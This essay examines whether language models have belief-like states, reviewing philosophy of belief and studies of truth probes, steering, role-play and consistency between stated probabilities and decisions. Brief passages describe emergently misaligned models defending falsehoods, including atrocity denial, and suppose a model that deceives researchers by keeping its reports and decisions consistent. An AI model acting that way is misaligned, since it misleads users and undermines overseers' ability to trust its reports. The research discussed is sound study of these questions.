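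A person's belief is usually both lasting and open to revision. Language models raise an unusual difficulty because information stored in their weights, such as the name of Chad's capital, lasts from one conversation to the next, but a user's correction normally lasts only for the current one.

A proto-belief needn't last long. A patient with severe amnesia may believe all morning that her sister is coming to lunch and forget it by the afternoon. But a state that vanished as soon as it had influenced a single word would not have time to support an inference or respond to an objection.

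### Who or what would have the belief

If a chatbot tells one user that her name is Ana and another that his name is Tom, the same network may have produced both sentences. It would be odd to say that the network believes its user has both names. The belief doesn't seem to belong to a particular computer either, since the company might use a different one for the next reply.

Chalmers argues that the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than the abstract model or an instance of it on some hardware. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an entity to an Amazon shopping cart to explain his view that it can be real. The cart depends on computers in several places, but the customer can still put a book in it and find the book there later.

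Another candidate is the character that the chatbot plays. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which pre-training teaches a model many characters and further training selects one of them, the "Assistant", with its own goals, beliefs and values. On this view, the Assistant could believe that N'Djamena is the capital in every conversation where it appears. Simon, a commenter on pauldfr's Substack, objects that talk of characters comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model, and would instead assign beliefs to separate agents, roughly one for each conversation.

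Chalmers's proposal works well for a belief about the user's name, which may exist only in one conversation. A belief about the name of Chad's capital is harder to assign, because the information is in the weights and any conversation can draw on it. But the weights also contain what flat-earthers say about the shape of the Earth, and storing information doesn't make the network a believer any more than it makes a library one. A better candidate for the believer is whatever uses the information as true while talking to the user.

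For the same reason, if a user asks the chatbot to play a pirate who thinks that Abéché is the capital of Chad, the pirate's opinion is no more the chatbot's belief than Hamlet's suspicions are the actor's. The chatbot may still take N'Djamena to be the capital and return to that answer when the game ends. If it could only carry on as the last character it had played, there might be nothing in the conversation stable enough to have beliefs.

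A user who accepts a chatbot's testimony is relying on whatever is answering her. Finding a belief-like state somewhere in the network doesn't help her much if that state belongs to the pirate or plays no part in the answer she gets.

### Representing and acting

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that language models have the internal representations that belief needs, but that it is unclear whether they have the right dispositions to act. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

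1. The system's internal states carry information about the world.
2. Those states help to cause what the system does.
3. The system reasons with them in ways that make sense in everyday psychological terms.
4. Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
5. They came to carry this information through some process of selection, as evolution might provide.

One of their main examples is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. It saw only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised all the legal positions. Probes that the researchers trained on its activations could tell whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

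This is good evidence that the network carried information about the board. For the other conditions, Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which altering a model's states changes its output, research on whether models can reason about the world, and representations of colours and directions that relate to each other much as the real ones do. They think training counts as a process of selection because it adjusts a network towards states that help it succeed.

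But a system can represent a board without believing anything about it. The Othello network seems to use its information for little except producing moves, much like the printer with its warning light. A person who believes that a square is black can also describe it, remember it after the game, or object if her opponent wrongly flips the piece.

Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory of belief combines internal representation with dispositions to act. They think the crucial question for a chatbot is whether its statements are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. If it told the same user to fly to N'Djamena or to avoid flying, depending on trivial changes in her wording, attributing beliefs and desires to it would explain little. They consider the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of real planning.

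Smolin and Wilder (2026) are more positive in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They report that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better when the model is more capable. These findings directly support the claim that highly capable models have quasi-beliefs. Whether they also have proto-beliefs depends partly on why the predictions succeed.

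If answering a question counts as an action, any state that influences the answer guides action, which makes the condition too easy to meet. Better evidence would come from a chatbot that used the same information for different purposes, such as answering a quiz question, booking a flight with an online tool and noticing a mistake on a map.

### Could there be a halfway state?

Donald Davidson held that nothing can have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. In his example, a man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson thought that surprise, unlike being startled, requires the man to notice that things are not as he took them to be. To notice that, he must understand the difference between what he believed and what is true, which means having the concept of belief. Davidson also thought that only a creature with language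 could show that it understood this difference.

Davidson had another reason for doubting that beliefs can appear one feature at a time. If a dog chases a cat and barks up at an oak tree, we may say it believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks what makes this a belief about an oak, or even a tree, when the dog lacks most of people's general beliefs about trees. In his view, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a state that doesn't fit into a largely coherent system isn't a belief.

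Davidson accepted that both children and the human species pass from having no thoughts to having them. He thought we lack a good vocabulary for the stages in between, because our words for mental states apply only together. If he is right, "proto-belief" is only a label for a stage we don't know how to describe.

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, list Davidson among the philosophers who think animals have no beliefs because they have no language. Others, influenced by Jerry Fodor, think animals might have beliefs because they could have an internal "language of thought" without speaking a language. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, offer a limited defence of another reply, that human mental abilities evolved gradually, so we should expect to find their precursors in other species. Gradual evolution makes intermediate states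 likely, but it doesn't show that they resemble belief, just as feathers were a precursor of flight even though the first feathered animals may not have flown at all.

Young children are a more serious problem for Davidson. Rakoczy (2012) describes a puzzle about when children begin to understand belief. Infants show some sensitivity to situations involving other people's beliefs in indirect tests, but children don't pass explicit tests until they are about four. In a typical explicit test, someone puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it.

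If having the concept of belief means passing such a test, Davidson's view implies that most three-year-olds believe nothing. It is very hard to accept that a three-year-old who tells her father the dog is in the garden, runs outside to find it and looks behind the shed when it isn't on the lawn has no belief about where the dog is. Davidson could say that the infants' sensitivity is enough for the concept of belief, but then the requirement is far less demanding, and some animals without language might meet it too.

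Chatbots have the opposite profile. They can discuss mistaken beliefs at length, so they may do better than the girl on a purely verbal test. Davidson would want to know whether they understand what they say, and their fluency alone can't settle that.

His coin example still shows the importance of being able to think that one was wrong. The girl changes where she looks when she doesn't find the dog, but she may not yet have this ability. Many adult practices depend on it, including apologising for a false statement and judging how far to trust oneself. We can treat it as part of full belief without requiring it for every belief-like state.

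### Minimal conditions

The arguments so far support a fairly demanding minimum. For something to have a proto-belief that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, it should have a state that meets these conditions:

1. The state represents N'Djamena as the capital and belongs to a set of states that are mostly accurate on plain matters of fact, though any one of them could be false.
2. It stays the same when someone rewords the question, and it supports at least simple inferences, such as that Abéché is not the capital.
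3. It works differently from states that represent what is only imagined, supposed or believed by someone else.
4. It helps to guide what the system does, and for more than one purpose.
5. It can change in response to evidence, along with other states that depend on it.
6. It lasts long enough to do these things, and it belongs to something we can identify, such as the virtual entity in a conversation.

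Uniformity isn't on the list because it mainly affects how easily researchers can find a belief. Consciousness isn't on the list either, though anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness will want to add it. The bacterium whose internal magnets guide it to safer water fails several conditions, since the magnets don't support inferences or distinguish what is true from what is only supposed. A three-year-old looking for her dog probably meets them all.

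A state could meet all six conditions and still fall short of full belief in several ways:

- **Range.** An adult can use what she believes for almost any purpose, including ones she has never thought of before. A proto-belief might guide only a few kinds of output.
- **Lasting revision.** An adult who learns that she was wrong about Chad usually still knows it next week. A chatbot's correction may end with the conversation.
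- **A stable believer.** An adult's beliefs belong to one person and combine with goals that she keeps from day to day. It may be much less clear which goals a chatbot's states serve, or whether the same believer is there tomorrow.
- **Awareness of error.** An adult can recognise that something she believed was false, and can wonder what else she has got wrong. A system with proto-beliefs might correct its answer without understanding that it had ever been mistaken.

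## What probes of a model's internal states have found

A user can't tell from the answer "N'Djamena" alone whether the model takes it to be true or is just completing a familiar phrase. Researchers have therefore used probes to look for differences in the model's activations between true and false statements. The early probes failed a simple test. Later ones do much better, but it is still unclear exactly what they detect.

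### How a truth probe works

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes the usual probing procedure. Researchers collect statements that they can confidently label as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each statement through the model and record the activations for its last token at one layer. They choose the last token because a token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence.

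The researchers then train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations, without access to the sentences themselves. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p(**x**) = σ(**w** · **x** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and b. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and b were 0. The total would be 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe would classify the statement as true. In a real model, **x** contains thousands of numbers.

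Training adjusts the weights until the probe gives high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. If we picture each list of activations as a point in space, the weights define a direction, and statements further along it get higher scores. Researchers call this a truth direction. They can also find one by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, a method called mass-mean probing.

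Finally, they test the probe on a subject absent from its training. A probe trained only on statements about cities might have learned which cities are in which countries, which would not help with statements about animals.

### Two early methods

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained probes on activations from Facebook's OPT 6.7b model for five of these subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, and they were fairly accurate.

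Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and an additional set of statements about capitals. The probes' accuracy on a new subject ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, though the capitals overlapped heavily with the cities in the training data. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

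| Test statements | Training statements | Last layer | Fourth-last | Eighth-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other subjects | 83% | 82% | 81% |
| Negated facts | Other subjects | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Negated facts | All subjects, plus negated company statements | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Companies | Other subjects | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Negated company statements | Other subjects | 56% | 46% | 43% |
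| Negated company statements | All subjects, plus negated facts | 57% | 63% | 60% |

Most of the probes trained without negations did worse than guessing. Adding negations of other statements to the training data helped only a little, even though the data then included the unnegated version of every test statement. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would have got wrong nearly everything it previously got right. These probes responded to negation, but not reliably. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that they had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences.

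Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a different method in 2022, which needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and relies on the fact that exactly one of them should be true. If the probe gives p₊ to the statement and p₋ to its negation, the training tries to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term, the consistency term, penalises a probe when the numbers it gives to a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The second, the confidence term, is the square of the smaller number, so it penalises a probe when neither number is close to 0. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" and 0.2 to "N'Djamena is not the capital of Chad". The consistency term is (1 − 0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Without the confidence term,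 a probe could get a loss of 0 by giving 0.5 to every statement; the term raises that loss to 0.25.

If the probe swaps the numbers, giving 0.2 to the true statement and 0.9 to its negation, the loss is still 0.05. The method therefore rewards the probe for putting a statement and its negation in opposite classes, whether or not those classes are true and false.

Burns and colleagues nevertheless reported accuracies often above 80%, slightly higher than those of the models' own answers. This suggested that a model sometimes represents a statement as true while calling it false. However, accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model in the study that, like LLaMA, predicts each token from those before it.

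When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and such a probe can't score below 50%. At the fourth-last layer, the probe had a loss of only 0.003. It gave an average of 0.99 to statements without a negation and 0.01 to those with one, so it had learned to detect "not". Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference, but that didn't work here. The statement pairs were simpler than the film reviews and other longer texts that Burns and colleagues mostly used, so this did not exactly repeat their experiment. It still shows that a probe can have almost no loss without detecting truth.

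### What else a probe might track

Levinstein and Herrmann think better training data would help with negation but leave a more general problem. They compare a truth probe to a classifier trained to tell cows from camels on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise grass, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. A truth probe might similarly learn to detect whether a statement is commonly believed or appears in textbooks.

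Researchers can't easily test whether a probe tracks truth or accepted opinion, because they can train and test it only on statements they can label with confidence, and most informed people tend to agree with those labels. The labels can also be wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the claim that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable. A probe that tracked what textbooks say would match that label better than one that tracked the truth.

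Removing the labels, as Burns and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem. Let *P* be any property of a statement *x*, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1

A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" could satisfy the consistency rule perfectly. Checking other rules of probability would rule out some properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this would be far from enough to single out truth.

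More recent studies rule out some of the simplest alternative explanations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found truth directions that worked on several kinds of statement, including negated ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether the wording of the statements could explain this success. In one test, a classifier that saw only the words was trained on statements about cities and their negations. It scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 96% and 99% on the same test in two sizes of Llama 2. The probes must have used something the model contributed, though it could still have been information about what people generally believe.

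The probes did less well when they were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is *smaller* than another. Their accuracy was 7% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger. The classifier that was given only the words scored 0%, presumably because it had learned to associate a large first number with truth.

*Represented but misread* (2026) offers a better explanation of the failures with negation. It applied probes trained on simple statements about cities and countries to negated versions of such statements. In the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes scored false negated statements higher than true ones on average. The truth direction represented whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation, so the false statement "N'Djamena is not in Chad" would tend to score as true. After fine-tuning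 on example prompts and responses, true statements scored higher on average in both models. The average score for true statements minus the average for false ones, in standard deviations, rose from −1.28 to +0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to +3.05 in Apertus.

The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements misclassified nearly all negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. A network may first represent the association between N'Djamena and Chad, and only later account for "not". Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of LLaMA 30b, so choosing too early a layer can't explain their results. But LLaMA 30b was a base model, and the results for OLMo 2 and Apertus suggest that fine-tuning might have helped.

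Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly may not reveal what the model takes to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the opinions the uncle acts on when he buys shares. A probe might extract accurate answers from a model's activations in the same way, so we also need to know whether the model uses what the probe has found.

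### All four criteria at once

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. They used linear probes, with controls to check that the probes weren't succeeding through their own flexibility. For example, researchers can train a second probe on the same activations with randomly assigned labels. If it learns these labels just as well, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

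Mendozza and Søgaard probed the residual stream and individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to, and it combines everything the network has computed so far. Attention heads are small components within each layer that bring in information from other tokens, and the output of one head is a much smaller part of what the network has computed.

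In probing experiments, large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which meets the criterion of accuracy. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results and makes it hard to maintain that Levinstein and Herrmann's early failures showed there was nothing for probes to find. It doesn't rule out that the probes detect something correlated with truth instead of truth itself.

To test use, Mendozza and Søgaard steered the models, which means changing their activations along the direction a probe has found. In its simplest form, steering replaces **x** with

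**x**′ = **x** + α**w**

where a positive α moves the statement towards "true" and a negative α moves it towards "false". This reliably changed what the models did next. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, likewise found that steering an internal signal of whether an answer is correct affected whether a model retracted it.

However, steering can change a model's answers to true-or-false questions without changing what it represents as true. The direction might only make the model more likely to answer "yes". A more informative test is to alter one claim and check whether the model's assessments of claims that depend on it also change.

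The results for coherence were weaker. Mendozza and Søgaard used calibrated probes and tested probes across datasets, and found only moderate coherence in all the models. A probe is calibrated if, for instance, about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. Calibration makes it easier to compare a probe's outputs as probabilities, such as those for a claim and its negation. Testing across datasets can show that a direction works for simple statements but not for statements logically related to them.

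Moderate coherence is compatible with having proto-beliefs, since Herrmann and Levinstein treat their criteria as matters of degree. People aren't perfectly coherent either. It is also unclear how much of the incoherence is in the models and how much comes from the probes. A model might represent a claim and its negation coherently while a linear probe measures them badly, just as a faulty thermometer can give inconsistent readings of a steady temperature.

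Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The diversity matters because a probe trained on narrow data can easily find a direction that works only for one subject, such as cities. The result is evidence for uniformity, since it suggests that models represent truth about different subjects similarly enough for one probe to detect it.

Mendozza and Søgaard describe the results for individual heads as particularly encouraging. If a few heads carry a clear truth signal, researchers can more easily investigate where it comes from and what it does. But a model has so many heads that some are likely to separate any particular set of true and false statements by luck, which makes controls and tests on new data especially important.

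Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their results support ascribing attitudes such as belief to language models under a minimal version of functionalism. Functionalism defines belief by its typical causes and effects, and the minimal version requires only a few of them. On that version, a state might count as a belief if it tracks the truth, fits reasonably well with similar states and influences behaviour. Someone who thinks, as Davidson did, that a believer must understand that it could be wrong can accept all the measurements and still reject the conclusion. Better probes would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much belief requires.

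### How the surrounding text affects a truth direction

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied whether a probe's classification of a statement as true or false changes sensibly when other statements come before it. In one example, the model receives a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight. It then reads two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during the winter there, followed by the claim that "June" is the correct answer. The premises should make the model less confident in that claim.

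The study measured how much a premise matters by comparing the probe's output for a claim with and without it:

Premise effect = p(claim, after the premise) − p(claim alone)

The researchers tested several kinds of probe on four models (Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b). A typical linear probe on Llama2-7b gave science claims an average score of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 with premises that supported the claim and 0.24 with premises that contradicted it. The probe was trained without premises, so the truth direction it found responds to relevant information in the text.

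But the probe responded almost as much to irrelevant text. When the researchers replaced the letters of a premise with random characters, the probe's output changed about as much, on average, as it did for the real premise. An unrelated premise had about 90% of the real premise's effect. A person who became much more or less sure that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad after reading random characters would be assessing the evidence poorly.

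The probes probably cause some of this problem. Text before a statement can change its activations in many ways, and a probe trained on statements without premises cannot learn which changes to ignore. When Schouten and colleagues included premises in the training, the same kind of probe responded much more strongly to relevant premises. The effects of random characters and unrelated premises fell to a little over half the effect of a relevant premise, which is still far from what coherence requires. The larger Llama model was not consistently better than the smaller one.

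The researchers also looked at premises that the text said were incorrect. In judging these premises, a model could rely on the text or on its own assessment. In its later layers, the fine-tuned version of OLMo relied more on the text than the base version did. So fine-tuning may lead a model to represent earlier statements in a conversation as true even when they conflict with its own assessment. This would be useful when a user describes her own circumstances, but risky when she makes a false claim, such as that the capital of Chad is Abéché.

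Schouten and colleagues steered Llama2-13b's representation of a premise towards "false" and left the text unchanged. The probe then assigned lower probabilities to claims that followed from the premise and higher probabilities to claims that it contradicted, with changes of up to about ten percentage points. The truth direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model draws inferences, which is hard to explain if it only makes the model more inclined to say "yes". However, the effect is modest, and the researchers measured it with the same direction they had used for steering, so it doesn't show how much the model's answers would have changed.

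### Does a model believe what its character says?

A chatbot playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance nineteenth-century physicists believed in. If it internally represents this claim as true whenever it says it, its internal state is just following the role it is playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether this happens in Llama 3.3 70B and, for the main comparisons, the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

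Researchers created 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five typical people of particular eras. For each character, they wrote 240 false statements on similar topics, 120 that the character would probably have believed and 120 that the character would probably have rejected. Because all the statements are false, any difference in how the model represents the two groups must come from something other than their truth.

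The researchers gave the models their characters in several ways. The least intensive was an instruction describing the character. They also tried showing the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, and fine-tuning it on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most intensive method, Open Character Training, trains a model on a written description of a character's voice and outlook, and then on the model's own reflections as that character.

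For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on many other subjects.

They trained linear probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. Because training can change the scale of a probe's scores, they converted each score *s* into

(*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

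where *F* is the average score for ordinary false statements and *T* is the average for true ones. On this scale, 0 is typical of a falsehood and 1 of a truth. Fine-tuning can also rotate the truth direction itself, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

They tested the models' behaviour too. They made the model state a false claim and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

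| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row is the most striking because the model played its characters very well. It identified itself as the character 98% of the time when asked who it was, but its internal representation of the character's false beliefs moved only a twentieth of the way from "false" to "true". When challenged, it often withdrew a claim without dropping the character. It defended 65% of the character's *true* beliefs, so it wasn't simply giving in to every challenge. Instructions and examples also changed what the models said but had little effect on how they represented it.

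This fits the distinction between a chatbot's own beliefs and those of a pirate it is pretending to be. A model that says the aether transmits light while playing a role may still represent the claim much as it did before it took on the role. A proto-belief must work differently from states that represent what is only imagined or supposed, and the results suggest that some models have states that meet this requirement.

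The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Under every method of giving the model a character, false claims the character would have believed scored higher, relative to their starting point, than false claims it would have rejected. With Open Character Training, Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, which makes it harder to say that the model is only acting.

The comparison with emergent misalignment needs care because the shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while the figures for behaviour cover a wider range of subjects. The contrast is still informative, since the misaligned model defended its falsehoods more often than ordinary truths (56% against 35%). The last two rows of the table also show that similar behaviour can accompany quite different internal changes.

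Sturgeon and colleagues admit that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. This is a serious concern here because "light travels through the aether" is a much more plausible falsehood than "Rome is the name of a country". After the model was fine-tuned on a character's answers, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, nearly halfway to "true", but they had scored almost as high before the training. Either the model is unsure about these claims or the probe is partly responding to how plausible they sound.

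To check that the probe wasn't simply detecting what the character would say, they trained another probe to separate the falsehoods each character would accept from those it would reject. The direction this second probe found was almost unrelated to the truth direction. The truth probe's scores also predicted behaviour to some extent. The model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so a score is a weak guide to whether the model will defend a particular claim.

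Another difficulty is that the researchers trained the probes on plain text but used them on conversations. When they tested the original probe in a conversational format, it could still tell true statements from false ones at layer 56 of Llama, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The shift of 0.12 for Open Character Training comes from layer 30, so it is less trustworthy than the shift of 0.20 at layer 56. The larger, more reliable figure strengthens the evidence that intensive character training changes how a model represents the truth.

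In all of these role-playing tests, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments and those of Schouten and colleagues, the researchers supplied the statements that the probes read. A student who can't remember the capital of Chad may still recognise "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" as true in a quiz. Similarly, a high probe score for that sentence suggests that a model can recognise the right answer, but doesn't establish that the same internal state produced the answer when a user asked.

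## Whether belief-like states guide what models do and hold under pressure

If someone says that a bridge is safe but walks an extra mile to avoid crossing it, we doubt that she believes it. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and on most accounts a state that never affected behaviour would not be a belief. A probe might show that a model represents the bridge as safe without showing that the model would send a lorry over it.

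A belief also has to survive some opposition. Someone who believes that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad might change her mind after reading an official announcement, but not because a friend would be hurt if she disagreed. Researchers have tested language models on both points, mostly by comparing what a model says with what it does.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. Suppose a model reads a patient's record and says there is a 30% chance of heart disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same record and decides whether to diagnose the disease. If the model believes the 30% figure, that figure should reflect everything it learned from the record about whether the patient is ill. Once we know the figure, the model's decision should not help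 us predict any better whether the patient has the disease.

Let *p* be the stated probability, *a* the action, and θ the patient's true condition, which is 1 if she has the disease and 0 if she doesn't. The requirement is that

Pr(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = Pr(θ = 1 | *p*)

In statistical terms, the action and the outcome must be independent, conditional on the stated probability.

Suppose the model assigns each of 200 patients a 30% probability of having the disease and diagnoses it in 50 of them. The table shows two possible outcomes. In both, 60 patients have the disease, so the stated probability is exactly right on average.

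| Decision | Patients | Ill, if the requirement holds | Ill, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the disease | 50 | 15 (30%) | 30 (60%) |
| Does not diagnose it | 150 | 45 (30%) | 30 (20%) |

In the last column, patients the model diagnosed are three times as likely to be ill as the others. Something in the records must have affected the model's decisions but not its stated probability.

The requirement follows from a fairly loose idea of rational choice. Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that chooses the probability *q*(*a*) of each possible action so as to maximise

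Σ *q*(*a*) · [*p* · *u*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*a*, 0)] − *C*(*q*)

Here *u*(*a*, 1) is the action's utility if the patient is ill and *u*(*a*, 0) is its utility if she isn't, so the bracketed part is the action's expected utility. The term *C*(*q*) lets the agent choose somewhat randomly, as people do when a choice is close. The record affects this sum only through *p*. Among patients with the same *p*, the agent therefore takes each action with the same probability, and any variation in what it does is unrelated to who is ill. Researchers don't need to know how the agent weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm.

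Yamin and colleagues need to assume that the model's preferences depend only on the action and the illness. A doctor might treat older patients more cautiously than younger ones at the same estimated risk. If she also underestimated how much age raises the risk, her decisions would carry extra information about who was ill, and she would fail the test even though she had reported her beliefs honestly. The researchers accept this limitation because behaviour alone can't distinguish such a preference from a belief.

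Passing the test doesn't prove belief either. A model that stated random numbers and made random diagnoses would pass, because its decisions would carry no information about anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. A model that meets both requirements behaves just like some roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief. It could still be deceiving the researchers if it were sophisticated enough to make its reports and decisions match.

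The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at both high and minimal reasoning effort. Two of the four tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used statistical models of fever and crying in children, built by a paediatrics expert. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test.

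To measure the size of the failures, the researchers checked how much better they could predict illness if they knew the model's decision as well as its stated probability. In the example above, predicting 30% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Using the decisions as well reduces it to 0.18, an improvement of 14%. The average improvement was about 15% for Llama and between 5% and 6% for the other models. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is true on average, but on heart disease the improvement was 22% for DeepSeek and 18% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

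The models did better on the requirement that their actions shift with their stated probabilities. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met it, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

The researchers also tested whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, a patient's overall risk should equal

Pr(ill | smoker) · Pr(smoker) + Pr(ill | non-smoker) · Pr(non-smoker)

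All the models tended to be much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor, even those whose decisions matched their probabilities well. A state can apparently guide decisions without being very coherent, so meeting one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria doesn't guarantee meeting another.

Failing the independence test is good evidence against identifying a model's belief with the number it states, but much weaker evidence that the model has no belief. If a nurse said "about 30%" of every patient but ordered tests for mostly the right ones, we would conclude that her judgment is better than her numbers, not that she has no beliefs about her patients. Similarly, a model whose decisions carry information beyond its stated number has used that information in making them.

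### One degree of belief behind many answers

If a stated number is only a rough reading of a belief, one can take many readings and look for the belief they have in common. This is how Smolin and Wilder tested models. They assumed that a model has a single degree of belief *z* about each case, between 0 and 1, and that the probability of a decision such as ordering a medical test depends on it as follows:

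logit Pr(orders the test) = α + β · logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case. They determine the decision threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to order the test or not. For instance, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the threshold is 20%. A larger β means the model switches more sharply from one choice to the other around the threshold.

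The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases of each of three kinds. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model answered 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

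Smolin and Wilder then inferred *z* from a model's answers to one group of questions and used it to predict the model's answers to the rest. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for less capable ones. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

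Some of the 13 decisions were the same choice in different words. One version told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing the disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if she didn't. At a probability of 20%, this bet has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so anyone who cares only about average points should accept it if and only if the probability is above 20%.

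Smolin and Wilder compared the probability thresholds that three models actually used. The thresholds of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B depended on how the choice was worded, and weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice worded differently. Wording had little effect on GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds were also closest to those in its instructions. Avoiding bets isn't necessarily irrational, since many people would rather not risk a loss. But a weaker model's belief can evidently affect all its decisions without affecting them as instructed.

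This trend counts against the idea that a strong model's apparent beliefs are just products of the question's wording, but it doesn't establish that the model has beliefs. A hospital's risk calculator, which turns a patient's details into a probability and compares it with a threshold, would be perfectly consistent, and nobody thinks it believes that the patient is ill. The strong models have a wider range than the calculator, because what Smolin and Wilder learned from two of the subjects let them predict decisions in the third. Still, each decision was separate, and the model was given all the details of the case.

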